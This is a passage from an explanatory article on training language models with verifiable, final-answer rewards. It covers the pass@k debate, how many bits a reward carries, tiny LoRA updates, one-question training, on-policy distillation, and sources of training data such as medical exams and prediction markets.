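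Examples in the prompt can make the first successes far more common. Before any training, Qwen2.5-3B put lists of words into alphabetical order correctly 1.3% of the time without examples and 8.7% with them. If every list were equally hard, a group of 16 answers would contain a success 19% of the time without examples and 77% with them. Training with ordinary GRPO raised the model's score to 53.3%, and training with the fading examples raised it to 75.7%.

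A harder test involved Q, a terse programming language for financial databases that little public code uses. The starting model's pretraining data included Q code, but the model solved none of the test problems. GRPO alone raised the share solved to 5.0%, and the fading examples raised it to 26.3%. GRPO alone had mostly taught the model to write valid Q, which it did 89.1% of the time, rather than to solve the problems. The 50 programs that served as examples contained no written reasoning. But the reward gave partial credit for each unit test a program passed, so the model could learn something before it solved a whole problem.

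Examples don't always help. Under RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, they raised the score on word sorting from 20.3% to 67.3% but lowered it on a matrix task from 8.7% to 1.7% and on a pattern-finding task from 10.3% to 8.0%. Hints also have a mixed record. In a small experiment in *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model the physical setup, in five forms, of problems it almost never solved. The hints changed how the model behaved during training, but Yang could not show that they improved performance on new problems more than plain reinforcement learning did.

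A developer can also start with questions that the model sometimes solves and hope that what it learns raises its pass rate on harder ones. This requires easier questions with answers, but no written reasoning. The questions must be ranked by how hard they are for the model, which may not match a person's judgement. In a Stanford student project, *SFT-Estimated Curriculum Learning for Rule-Based RLOO Fine-Tuning*, Felix (2025) found that a hand-made ordering led to collapse when rewards were rare, while an ordering based on the model's own results, combined with gentler training settings, prevented it. The evidence is thin because several settings changed at once and the test had only 50 prompts.

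### Does the training add abilities or make them reliable?

If RLVR can only reinforce attempts the model already makes, perhaps it never teaches anything new. Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a question is correct. For a question with pass rate *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose that a base model has pass rates of 10% and 1% on two questions, and that reinforcement learning changes them to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per question, the base model almost always solves both, for an average of 96%, while the trained model averages only 50% because it can no longer solve the second question.

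In April 2025, Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in real models. As Yang summarises their results, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once the number of attempts, *k*, reached the hundreds. The base models could solve almost all the problems that the trained models could. On MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, only 0% to 1% of all problems were solvable by the trained model but not the base model, with up to 1,024 attempts.

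Two replies followed within months. Liu and colleagues argued that most reinforcement learning runs are too short. Their recipe, ProRL, trains for many more steps on a wide range of tasks and periodically resets the reference model. They reported that the trained model solved problems that the base model failed even with extensive sampling. Yuan and colleagues argued that a model that has learned two skills separately can learn through reinforcement learning to apply one to the result of the other.

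The second reply is hard to test in an ordinary language model, since nobody can be sure what its pretraining contained. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a small artificial setting in which they could check. It has 20 symbols and rules that let a symbol stand for a string, such as *b* for *dff*. The model must reduce a long string to a single symbol. The researchers pretrained a transformer from scratch on chains of steps that each used one rule, then trained it with GRPO, using a reward that depended on the final symbol and the format, not on whether the steps followed the rules.

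The model could write only 256 tokens, and the harder problems needed more single-rule steps than would fit. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After GRPO, the model solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts, although its training had included no problems that hard. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as turning *bae* straight into *a* when the rules turn *ae* into *c* and *bc* into *a*.

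The shortcuts appeared reliably only if the pretraining text contained runs of several shrinking steps. When the text had the same number of shrinking steps but they were scattered, the model didn't develop the shortcuts in the same way. Repeated SFT on correct attempts also produced some shortcuts, but along with many more invalid steps.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits after a round of SFT on single steps. The starting model rarely solved circuits too long for its token limit, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each. It also used a shortcut that training had never required, and did so correctly in seven of nine cases.

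**How the token limit affects the dispute.** Yang's study, from October 2026, suggests a reason the two sides reach different answers. It compares 20 publicly released models trained by outcome rewards, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, against the models they started from. It splits each change in accuracy into three parts: finishing, reliability and reach. Finishing means answering before the tokens run out, and reliability means answering correctly when the model does finish. Reach covers problems that one model solves and the other gets wrong in all eight attempts, despite finishing every time. It is a net figure, so problems that only the starting model solves count against the trained one.

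When the starting model often ran out of tokens, most of the change in accuracy came from how often answers were finished. When it had enough room, most of the gain came from more reliably solving problems it could already solve some of the time. This reliability rose on physics problems in all 16 comparisons where running out of tokens was rare. Solving problems that had been beyond the starting model added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model seemed to have solved, only 3.5% held up after more sampling and a closer reading.

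By this standard, some of what Abdulsalam and colleagues observed would count as finishing. Their hard problems were hard because the step-by-step solution didn't fit, and a starting model with more room might have solved them slowly. The shortcuts were new and valid procedures, and solving a problem in fewer steps is useful, but this differs from solving a problem whose steps the model doesn't know.

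Yang's study also bears on longer training. It includes a later version of ProRL, and at that model's own token limit, its entire gain on physics came from finishing its answers. Across the 20 models, the number of training steps had little relation to reach. These results don't settle whether longer training extends reach, because all 20 started from models that had already learned to write long reasoning traces, mostly by distillation, and so had less left to discover. The study also used only eight attempts, far fewer than the hundreds in the original dispute.

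Other results from 2026 are mostly similar. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, tracked accuracy on the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME while training Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose mainly on the questions that started out easiest, and most of the questions that the model failed in all 32 attempts at the start still had no successes at the end. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such training, reports that with 64 attempts per problem, a base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the 10 that the base model had failed, so the team cancelled a planned longer run. The team hadn't tried ProRL's recipe, so this result applies to ordinary training.

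The difficulty of the training questions also seems to matter. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that training on easy questions lowers pass@128, while training on hard ones raises it and helps the model solve some problems it had never solved before. However, a long run on hard questions makes the model forget easy ones. Besides saving computation, a filter that keeps questions with 1 success in 16 attempts therefore retains the questions most likely to expand what the model can do.

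As of late 2026, the evidence favours Yue and colleagues' view that ordinary training runs mainly make a model better at using what it already knows. Their opponents are right that this isn't a fixed limit, because reinforcement learning can build procedures that the starting model almost never produces, provided that pretraining supplied the pieces in a usable form. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so these conclusions may not hold for the much larger runs at leading companies.

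### Where the need for reasoning text goes

On either view of the dispute, the model must already be able to write attempts that sometimes succeed. Training on a final-answer reward selects among those attempts and can combine known steps into new procedures, but it doesn't supply the steps. R1-Zero needed no traces in fine-tuning because its pretraining data was full of worked mathematics and code. Llama-3.2-3B lacked that preparation and needed 43,500 traces and a lot more mathematical text before it could learn well from weak rewards. If the fine-tuning data contains no reasoning text, the model must therefore learn from such text earlier, either in pretraining, which someone else has usually paid for, or in a small cold start.

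A project doesn't need written reasoning if its starting model already solves a fair share of the questions some of the time, by reasoning rather than guessing. A developer can check this before paying anyone to write solutions, for example by sampling 16 attempts at each of 200 questions. That makes 3,200 responses, which is much less work than a training run. If many questions have between 1 and 15 successes, and a sample of the successful traces makes sense, the training data needs only questions and correct answers. If nearly every question has no successes, the cheapest options are a stronger starting model or easier questions. If neither is available, the project does need written reasoning, but it may need only enough to produce the first successes.

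## How many examples are needed, and what each one teaches

DeepSeek published an inventory of the data behind DeepSeek-R1, which makes it possible to count what each kind of training had to store. Guo and colleagues list the questions for reward training and the examples for the main SFT stage:

| Category | Questions for reward training | SFT examples | Average tokens per SFT example |
|---|---|---|---|
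| Mathematics | 26,000 | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Programming | 17,000, plus 8,000 bug fixes | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 22,000 | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 15,000 | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General (writing, factual questions and so on) | 66,000 | 177,812 | 1,420 |

The mathematics questions for reward training average 122 tokens, so all 26,000 come to about 3.2 million tokens, plus a short reference answer for each. The mathematics solutions for SFT come to about 2.4 billion tokens, roughly 760 times as many. Science and logic questions are also short, at about 161 and 420 tokens. For the general questions, the reward came from models that rate responses rather than from an answer key.

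These figures compare how much data DeepSeek had to store, not how efficient the two methods are. Reward training was meant to improve the model's reasoning, while the SFT stage also covered skills such as writing and translation. The SFT solutions also depended on reward training, because DeepSeek made them by rejection sampling from a model that had already been through one round of it. DeepSeek then discarded traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. People did much less of the writing than models did. For the cold start, annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more traces in that style, and people checked the results.

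The stored questions also leave out most of the text that reward training uses. R1-Zero generated 5.3 million attempts during training. If they averaged 5,000 tokens each, that would be 27 billion tokens, about six times the whole SFT dataset.

### At most one bit per attempt

A right-or-wrong score says very little about an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long. Information theory gives a way to measure how little. Learning that something with probability *p* has happened provides log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, so a surprising result is worth more than an expected one. An attempt at a question with pass rate *p* scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 the rest of the time. On average, its score therefore carries:

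$$H(p) = p \log_2 \frac{1}{p} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1}{1-p}$$

| Pass rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 25% or 75% | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.01 | 88 |

A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of information per attempt on average, when the pass rate is 50%. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a success gives about 10 bits, but each of the many failures between successes gives almost none. The eight attempts at the Weng problem, which had a pass rate of 25%, give about 6.5 bits in total.

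A written solution provides a signal at every token, and the SFT loss measures that signal in bits if the logarithm is base 2. If the average were only half a bit per token, a typical mathematics solution in DeepSeek's SFT data would carry about 3,000 bits.

### How small the change to the model can be

If reward training delivers so little information, a model should need few adjustable parameters to absorb it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, from an AI company that offers a fine-tuning service, tests this prediction. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights of a model alone and trains a small correction to each weight matrix *W*:

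$$W' = W + \gamma B A$$

Here *γ* is a fixed scaling factor, *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* is a short, wide one. The rank is their shared inner dimension. At rank 1, *B* has a single column and *A* a single row, so there are far fewer numbers to train than in *W*.

One of the experiments trained on about 10,000 mathematics questions with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards for its 320,000 attempts provided at most 320,000 bits. For Llama-3.1-8B, even a rank-1 LoRA has about 3 million parameters, almost ten times that number. As predicted, rank-1 LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning, both on these questions and on GSM8K. In SFT, small LoRAs did worse than full fine-tuning on large datasets once they ran out of capacity. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the work, says that LoRA needs about 67% as much computation as full fine-tuning.

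Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, fixes a few random directions in which the weights can change. Training sets only how far to move in each direction, and many layers can share the same settings. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they got these scores on GSM8K:

| Trained parameters | Reward training | SFT |
|---|---|---|
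| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The reward run made about 90,000 attempts, whose scores contained at most about 90,000 bits of information. Most of the benefit of those scores fitted into 208 bits of changes to the model.

Morris and colleagues attribute the gap between the columns to how each method separates useful information from noise. Over many attempts, useful features are consistently associated with higher rewards, while the effects of irrelevant wording cancel out. A written solution doesn't mark which parts matter, so SFT has to fit the wording of "12 dollars an hour is 12/60" as well as the idea of converting hours to minutes, and a tiny update lacks the capacity for both.

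Part of the 15-point gain from training 13 parameters may have little to do with reasoning. Under the settings used in the paper's other experiments, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 parameters raised that to only 91.8%. The average over six mathematics tests is better evidence. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion were trained. Llama models needed larger updates than Qwen models, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. SFT might also have needed less capacity if it had used solutions written by the model itself instead of existing ones.

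Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the effect of reward training in the text a model writes. They had Qwen3-4B-Base solve 120 AIME problems and, whenever its most likely next token differed from that of a reward-trained copy, used the copy's token. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the copy's own 19.3%. Making the base model start every solution with "Alright", the copy's usual opening, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%.

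These few tokens had large effects because everything the model wrote afterwards depended on them. For example, the solutions became almost twice as long. The experiment needed the reward-trained copy at every step to show where the two models disagreed, so it explains what training changed but isn't a way to skip the training.

### Why so few bits can be enough

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that the shortage of information is a serious weakness of reward training. He estimates that a model can still gain about 3 bits from each token late in pretraining. A 10,000-token attempt scored as right or wrong provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, and a million-token task provides less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that reward training provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times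 less information than pretraining for the same amount of computation.

Ord points out that these are upper limits, and a model may not learn everything that pretraining offers. Scores with partial credit can carry more than one bit. Information also varies in value, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely does. He expects reward training to produce narrower models, which become very good at the tasks they train on but gain fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere.

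Reward training often improves a model within a few hundred steps, which is hard to reconcile with such extreme inefficiency. Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, at first agreed with Ord but later changed his mind. He argues that the very few bits a reward provides are all about success at the task, while next-token training provides far more information, most of it about predicting words, which is noise for someone who only wants correct answers.

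This would also explain why reward training needs a capable starting model. A small amount of well-aimed information can move a model a short distance in the right direction, but it can't teach a language from scratch. Millidge sees the growing use of mid-training, extra pretraining on text similar to the target tasks, as a way to shorten that distance. This account fits the Llama experiment in the previous section, where extra mathematical text and reasoning traces made weak rewards useful.

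Millidge calls his argument speculative. Part of his support for it is that SFT on a model's own successful attempts works less well than reward training. He treats this as established, but Chaudhry found a large gap between the two methods and Xiong and colleagues found only a small one. Giving every token in an attempt the same score adds noise that takes many attempts to average out. Extracting information can therefore take a lot of computation even when the information takes up little storage.

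### Training on a single question

The number of questions can also be very small. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on one geometry question. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on a set of 1,209 questions that included this one. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, while training on the full set raised it to 35.9%.

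Another question, about how fast the wind must blow to exert a certain pressure on a sail, worked nearly as well. The untrained model usually got every step right except the last, a cube root. The reference answer was 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate, and correcting it made little difference. Changing it to 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, lowered the MATH-500 score after training from 74.8% to 57.0%. Changing it to an implausibly large number that the model never gave lowered the score less, to 64.4%. This agrees with the evidence that wrong reference answers do the most harm when they match a mistake the model already makes.

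The model answered the training question correctly almost every time within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising for well over 1,000 more. An extra term in the training objective rewarded variety in the model's answers, so it still made occasional mistakes. With 1,024 attempts per step, even a 99% pass rate leaves about 80 bits of information in each step's pass/fail results. Late in training, the model's reasoning on the training question mixed correct calculations with gibberish in several languages, but its answers to test questions stayed readable.

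As with the eight-question results in the previous section, most of the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. Wang and colleagues measured part of this effect by rewarding any response that had a readable final answer, right or wrong. Training on the sail question with this reward raised the MATH-500 score to 65.4%, a gain about four-fifths as large as the one from rewarding correct answers. Using all 1,209 questions with the same reward gave 65.0%. Up to 40% of the untrained model's responses on MATH-500 ended in repetition, so learning to finish a solution helped a great deal. For the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, putting the sail question and a model-written solution in the prompt raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. Training on the question instead raised it to 79.2%.

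The method helped Llama-3.2-3B much less, raising its average from 17.5% to 19.0%, although training on the full set of questions raised it only to 19.8%.

In *Mirage or Method*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training on a single question brought broad improvement only on tasks where the model already had a high pass@k. On unfamiliar logic puzzles, one question generally helped only with its own type of puzzle. Ordinary reward training with a full set of questions and correct answers still worked on these puzzles, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score from 1.5% to 42.6% on a collection with 35 types of puzzle.

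The choice of question makes some difference. *One Sample to Rule Them All*, a follow-up from January 2026, reports that one well-chosen mathematics question also improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial question combining several subjects worked even better. But finding a good question can require a large dataset. Wang and colleagues ranked their candidates by first training on all 1,209 questions for 500 steps and checking which ones had pass rates that varied the most.

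Using one question doesn't save computation either. The model trained on the sail question had made 1.9 million attempts at it by step 1,860, when it reached its best MATH-500 score. A small set of questions with correct answers may be enough for a developer whose model is already good at the task, but teaching a model something less familiar still requires many different questions.

### What the attempts cost

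Reward training replaces the cost of writing solutions with the cost of generating attempts. As a rough comparison, if an expert earns 50 dollars an hour and takes half an hour to write a solution, ten thousand solutions would cost 250,000 dollars. Alibaba's Qwen team used 17,920 hours of processor time for one reward-training run, according to Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*. At an assumed 2 dollars an hour, that would cost about 36,000 dollars.

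The comparison depends heavily on the subject. Someone can write out the Weng solution in a minute, while a solution to a hard research problem may take days. Computing costs rise with the number and length of attempts and the size of the model. Reward training still requires correct reference answers, which took experts a lot of time for BIRD-Platinum. A written solution can help train any number of later models, whereas reward training requires each new model to make its own attempts.

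Reward training removes the need for written solutions, but it may not take less computation than training on solutions written by another model. In the same article, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 model-written examples and reached 60% on the 2024 AIME. By extending the trend, the company estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million examples and about as much computation as the Qwen team's reward run, which reached 67.6%.

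Training on final-answer rewards is slower than SFT partly because the model has to write each attempt one token at a time, whereas in SFT it can process all the tokens of an existing solution at once. The attempt then often yields only a single bit of feedback, which is whether the final answer was correct.

### Scoring every token with a teacher

On-policy distillation gets much more out of each attempt. The student writes its own attempts, as in RLVR, and the teacher then works out how likely it would have been to write each token. The advantage of a token is:

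$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student does become more common, and tokens that it finds less likely become rarer. Here is how this might look on the Weng problem, treating each step as if it were one token:

| Student's step | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
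|---|---|---|---|
| Converts the minutes | 0.35 | 0.95 | +1.0 |
| Starts to multiply 12 by 50 | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.0 |
| Writes 600 after "12 × 50 =" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

Unlike GRPO, the method penalizes the decision to skip the conversion but not the wrong answer of 600, because 12 times 50 is 600. Thinking Machines saw the same pattern when a teacher scored a real attempt at a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan.

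This training needs only questions and a teacher, not written solutions, reference answers or a verifier. LMSYS (2026) describes a software implementation in which a Qwen model, trained this way with the task reward set to zero, learned to reason more briefly without losing performance. The teacher's token probabilities must be available, which in practice usually means using a model with downloadable weights. The teacher should also split text into the same tokens as the student.

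The savings in computation can be large. In the Qwen team's results, a model that began at 55.0% on the 2024 AIME reached 74.4% with 1,800 hours of processor time, while reward training reached only 67.6% and used about ten times as much processor time. Thinking Machines raised its own model from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. It estimated that continuing with SFT would have taken 9 times as much computation if the extra teacher-written examples already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them first. Both estimates depend on the company's extrapolation to 2 million examples.

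Both students had already gone through SFT on a teacher's output (400,000 examples in Thinking Machines' case), so neither result shows that a model can do without reasoning traces altogether. The figures also exclude the resources used to create the teacher.

On-policy distillation scores every token, so a few questions can teach a model nearly as much as thousands. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 1.5 billion parameters on a single mathematics question. After 300 steps, it averaged 68.5% on three tests, compared with 69.8% for training on about 17,000 questions. The single question gave 87% of the full dataset's gain at that point, but only 72% by step 1,000. Sixteen questions on different topics matched the full dataset. On the same single question, on-policy distillation improved the student more than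 twice as much as RLVR did, because RLVR's reward provided little training signal once the student almost always answered correctly.

Unlike in RLVR, the student didn't have to be able to solve the question. A question it never got right worked as well as one it always got right. Prompts with no problem in them worked nearly as well as real problems. Fu and colleagues explain this by the variety of situations that come up while the student writes. They sorted these situations into 200 groups and found that attempts at one question reached 71.5% of the groups that came up in training on the full dataset, while attempts at sixteen questions reached 98.9%. The students in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, but developers of much larger models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, also use on-policy distillation alongside SFT and reward training.

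The teacher also limits what the method can achieve. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, an earlier study, found that the method works only if the two models reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student didn't encounter in its own training, so a higher test score alone isn't enough. The student also learns to produce whatever the teacher assigns high probability, including mistakes, because nothing in the method checks the answers. A developer who wants to surpass the best available model has no teacher to use, so the training signal has to come from another source, such as a set of questions with correct answers.

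## Which fields gain usable training data

People record results far more often than reasoning. An exam board keeps the answer key, a hospital keeps the final diagnosis and a laboratory keeps the measurement, but the thinking behind them usually goes unrecorded. RLVR can use these records without written reasoning if a developer can split each one into a question and a result that a program can check.

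| Existing record | Question for the model | Stored result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam bank | The exam question and its options | The correct letter | Compare the letters |
| Repaired software bug | The bug report and the faulty code | Tests that the repaired code passes | Run the tests |
| Hospital file | Symptoms and findings from before the diagnosis | The diagnosis that a biopsy later confirmed | Match the name of the disease |
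| Measurement log | A description of the sample or device | The measured value | Compare within a tolerance |
| Closed prediction market | A question about an event and the news up to a certain date | What happened | Score the stated probability |

DeepSeek-R1's reward data came partly from the first two kinds of record. According to Guo and colleagues, nearly half of its multiple-choice science questions were about chemistry, and its bug fixes came from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each fix comes with tests that the faulty code fails. Programmers usually write such tests to protect their own software, and nobody had to write out how to find the fix.

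*GPU Forecasters* (2026) trains a model to predict how much faster one version of a small graphics-chip program will run than another, choosing from eight ranges. The correct answer comes from speeds measured on the chip. The training set left out programs that failed to run, so the model got no practice at predicting failure. Many laboratory archives probably have the same gap, because people tend to file the experiments that worked.

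Hospital files are harder to use than the table suggests, because the question has to leave out everything the doctors wrote once they knew the answer. A referral to a cancer ward, for example, reveals much of the answer. The best-documented medical example avoids this problem by using exam questions.

### Medicine from exam questions

In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a medical model called AlphaMed without any reasoning traces in the fine-tuning data. They started from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The training set had 19,178 multiple-choice questions, 10,178 from the US medical licensing exam and the rest from Indian medical entrance exams. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it ended with the right letter in a box and 0 otherwise. They trained with GRPO, using eight attempts per question, for 300 steps of 64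 questions each, or about one pass through the data.

The fairest comparison is with HuatuoGPT-o1, which started from the same Llama models. Its developers first fine-tuned it on reasoning traces from an OpenAI model, then trained it with reinforcement learning using a separate reward model.

| Model | MedQA (US licensing exam) | GPQA, medical questions | MedXpertQA (expert level) |
|---|---|---|---|
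| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.7% | 42.7% | 13.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | 72.6% | 55.4% | 16.8% |
| AlphaMed 8B | 76.2% | 58.4% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.4% | 55.7% | 21.3% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 70B | 83.3% | 66.7% | 26.4% |
| AlphaMed 70B | 87.5% | 77.5% | 32.6% |

The two projects also used different training questions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the traces alone. But it still shows that a developer with only exam papers and answer keys could match or beat a more expensive recipe.

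The size of an archive turned out to be a poor guide to its value. Liu and colleagues also had 211,268 questions from PubMedQA, which a program had made by turning the abstracts of research papers into yes-or-no questions. The program chose each answer by looking for negative wording in the abstract. To compare the sources, the team trained the 8B model on 1,200 questions from each, balanced by difficulty, and then on 2,400. These are the average scores over six medical tests:

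| Source of questions | 1,200 questions | 2,400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| US licensing exam | 59.0% | 59.9% |
| Indian entrance exams | 57.4% | 58.8% |
| PubMedQA, labelled by a program | 55.7% | 55.6% |

The model soon got nearly all of the PubMedQA questions right, which left few groups of attempts with both right and wrong answers. Adding PubMedQA to the exam questions lowered the average score, so the final training set excludes it. The model improved most from training on the licensing questions, which describe a patient at length. Liu and colleagues suggest using question length as a rough guide to how informative a medical dataset is, but they compared only three datasets.

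Liu and colleagues also found that training on only the easiest questions, which the untrained model already answered correctly in at least four of five attempts, was enough to match HuatuoGPT-o1 on several tests. They take this as a sign that high scores may not reflect real progress in reasoning. All six tests also have a fixed set of answers to choose from, which doctors don't have when they see a patient.

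### Quantum circuits, where the reasoning is free too

In some fields, a program can compute the steps as easily as the answer. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (Ip, Myers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from quantum computing. A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations, called gates, on quantum bits, or qubits. Measuring the qubits at the end gives a random string of 0s and 1s, and the model has to predict the probability of each string. For small circuits, an ordinary simulator computes both these probabilities and the state after every gate, so the team could produce a full reasoning trace for any such circuit with almost no extra work.

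Qwen3-8B was trained in two ways. One was SFT on the simulator's traces. The other began with SFT on 150,000 traces, a third of them about circuits and the rest about mathematics and programming, and continued with GRPO. The GRPO reward was 1 if the predicted probabilities were close enough to the true ones. The mathematics and programming traces were included because, after SFT on circuits alone, the model wrote almost the same response every time, and GRPO provides no learning signal when all the attempts in a group are identical.

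The table shows the average error on circuits made of fixed gates. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and true probabilities, so 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 means that the two distributions don't overlap.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Circuits like those in training (1–5 qubits, up to 50 gates) | Longer circuits (51–70 gates) | Larger circuits (6–7 qubits) |
|---|---|---|---|
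| None | 0.448 | 0.595 | 0.532 |
| SFT on answers alone | 0.493 | 0.572 | 1.000 |
| SFT on traces | 0.016 | 0.068 | 1.000 |
| SFT on traces, then GRPO | 0.045 | 0.149 | 0.955 |

On familiar circuits, models made near-perfect predictions when trained with traces but showed none of the hoped-for improvement without them. On larger circuits, the untrained model beat all the trained ones. Ip and colleagues didn't try GRPO without traces, so we can't tell from the study how well that would have worked. But such a field has little to gain from dropping traces, since the simulator writes them automatically. The fields with the most to gain are those that have a record of the result but no easy way to recover the steps.

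### Forecasts that have come true or failed

Forecasting is a good example of a field that gains usable training data. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that good reasoning about the future is hard to collect because people find forecasting hard. But the outcomes eventually become known, and prediction markets, where people bet on events, keep organized records of them.

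The reward has to change, because a good forecast is a probability. The usual choice is based on the Brier score, which is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the event's true chance is *q*, the average score is:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y)^2\big] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

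The first term is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the score rewards honest forecasts. The second term comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. A model may reason perfectly, give an event a 90% chance, and still score badly because the event doesn't happen. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) warn that rewarding a single outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises what happened.

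Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* that ordinary GRPO makes this worse. Suppose an event has a true chance of 90%, and half of the model's attempts say 90% while the other half say 100%. The 90% forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.09 and the 100% forecasts 0.10, where lower is better. When the event happens, the 100% forecasts score better by 0.01. When it doesn't, they score worse by 0.19. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, so both gaps produce the same advantages, +1 for the better forecasts and −1 for the worse. The overconfident forecasts therefore get the positive advantage nine times out of ten.

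That matches what happened in training. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share fell to 7.9%, but some responses turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so the team added penalties for both.

Their model had 14 billion parameters and had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces. It trained on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, each with news headlines from before a chosen date, and in a larger run on another 100,000 questions that a company's software had generated. It saw each question only once, in order of date, because repeating questions taught it the outcomes. On 1,265 later questions, the Brier scores were:

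| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| The trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 |

A small model therefore outperformed a much larger one from the same period, but Polymarket bettors still did much better than both. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post with the forecasting company Mantic, describes a similar result for a larger open model, which did slightly better than the leading general models after training on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions.

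In October 2026, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues trained an open Qwen model on 2,113 Polymarket questions, letting it search for its own evidence during training (*Do Your Own Research*). On 265 new questions, the trained model scored 0.254, where lower is better, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. Both scores are slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although the paper presents the result as beating the frontier. The questions were hard because the team kept only those on which the market was undecided, but the market itself still scored 0.189. The clearer improvement was in calibration, or how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. The average calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

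A question about the past is a fair test of forecasting only if the model can't find out what happened. Afifi and colleagues filter every search result by blocking certain websites, removing anything dated after the cutoff and using a second model to look for indirect hints. Chandak and colleagues avoid search engines and use monthly snapshots of the news instead, because publishers update old pages and search rankings can reveal later events. They also note that a fixed set of forecasting questions loses value with each new generation of models, whose pretraining data will include the outcomes. Exam questions, such as one on the treatment of pneumonia, don't lose value in this way.

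### Proofs, and work with no answer to match

Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of DeepSeek-R1's reward data because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. A proof has no separate final answer to compare, since the reasoning is the result. Proof checkers can grade proofs written in a language such as Lean. A mathematician or a model writes the proof as a kind of program, and the checker verifies every step. The reward is 1 if the checker accepts the proof.

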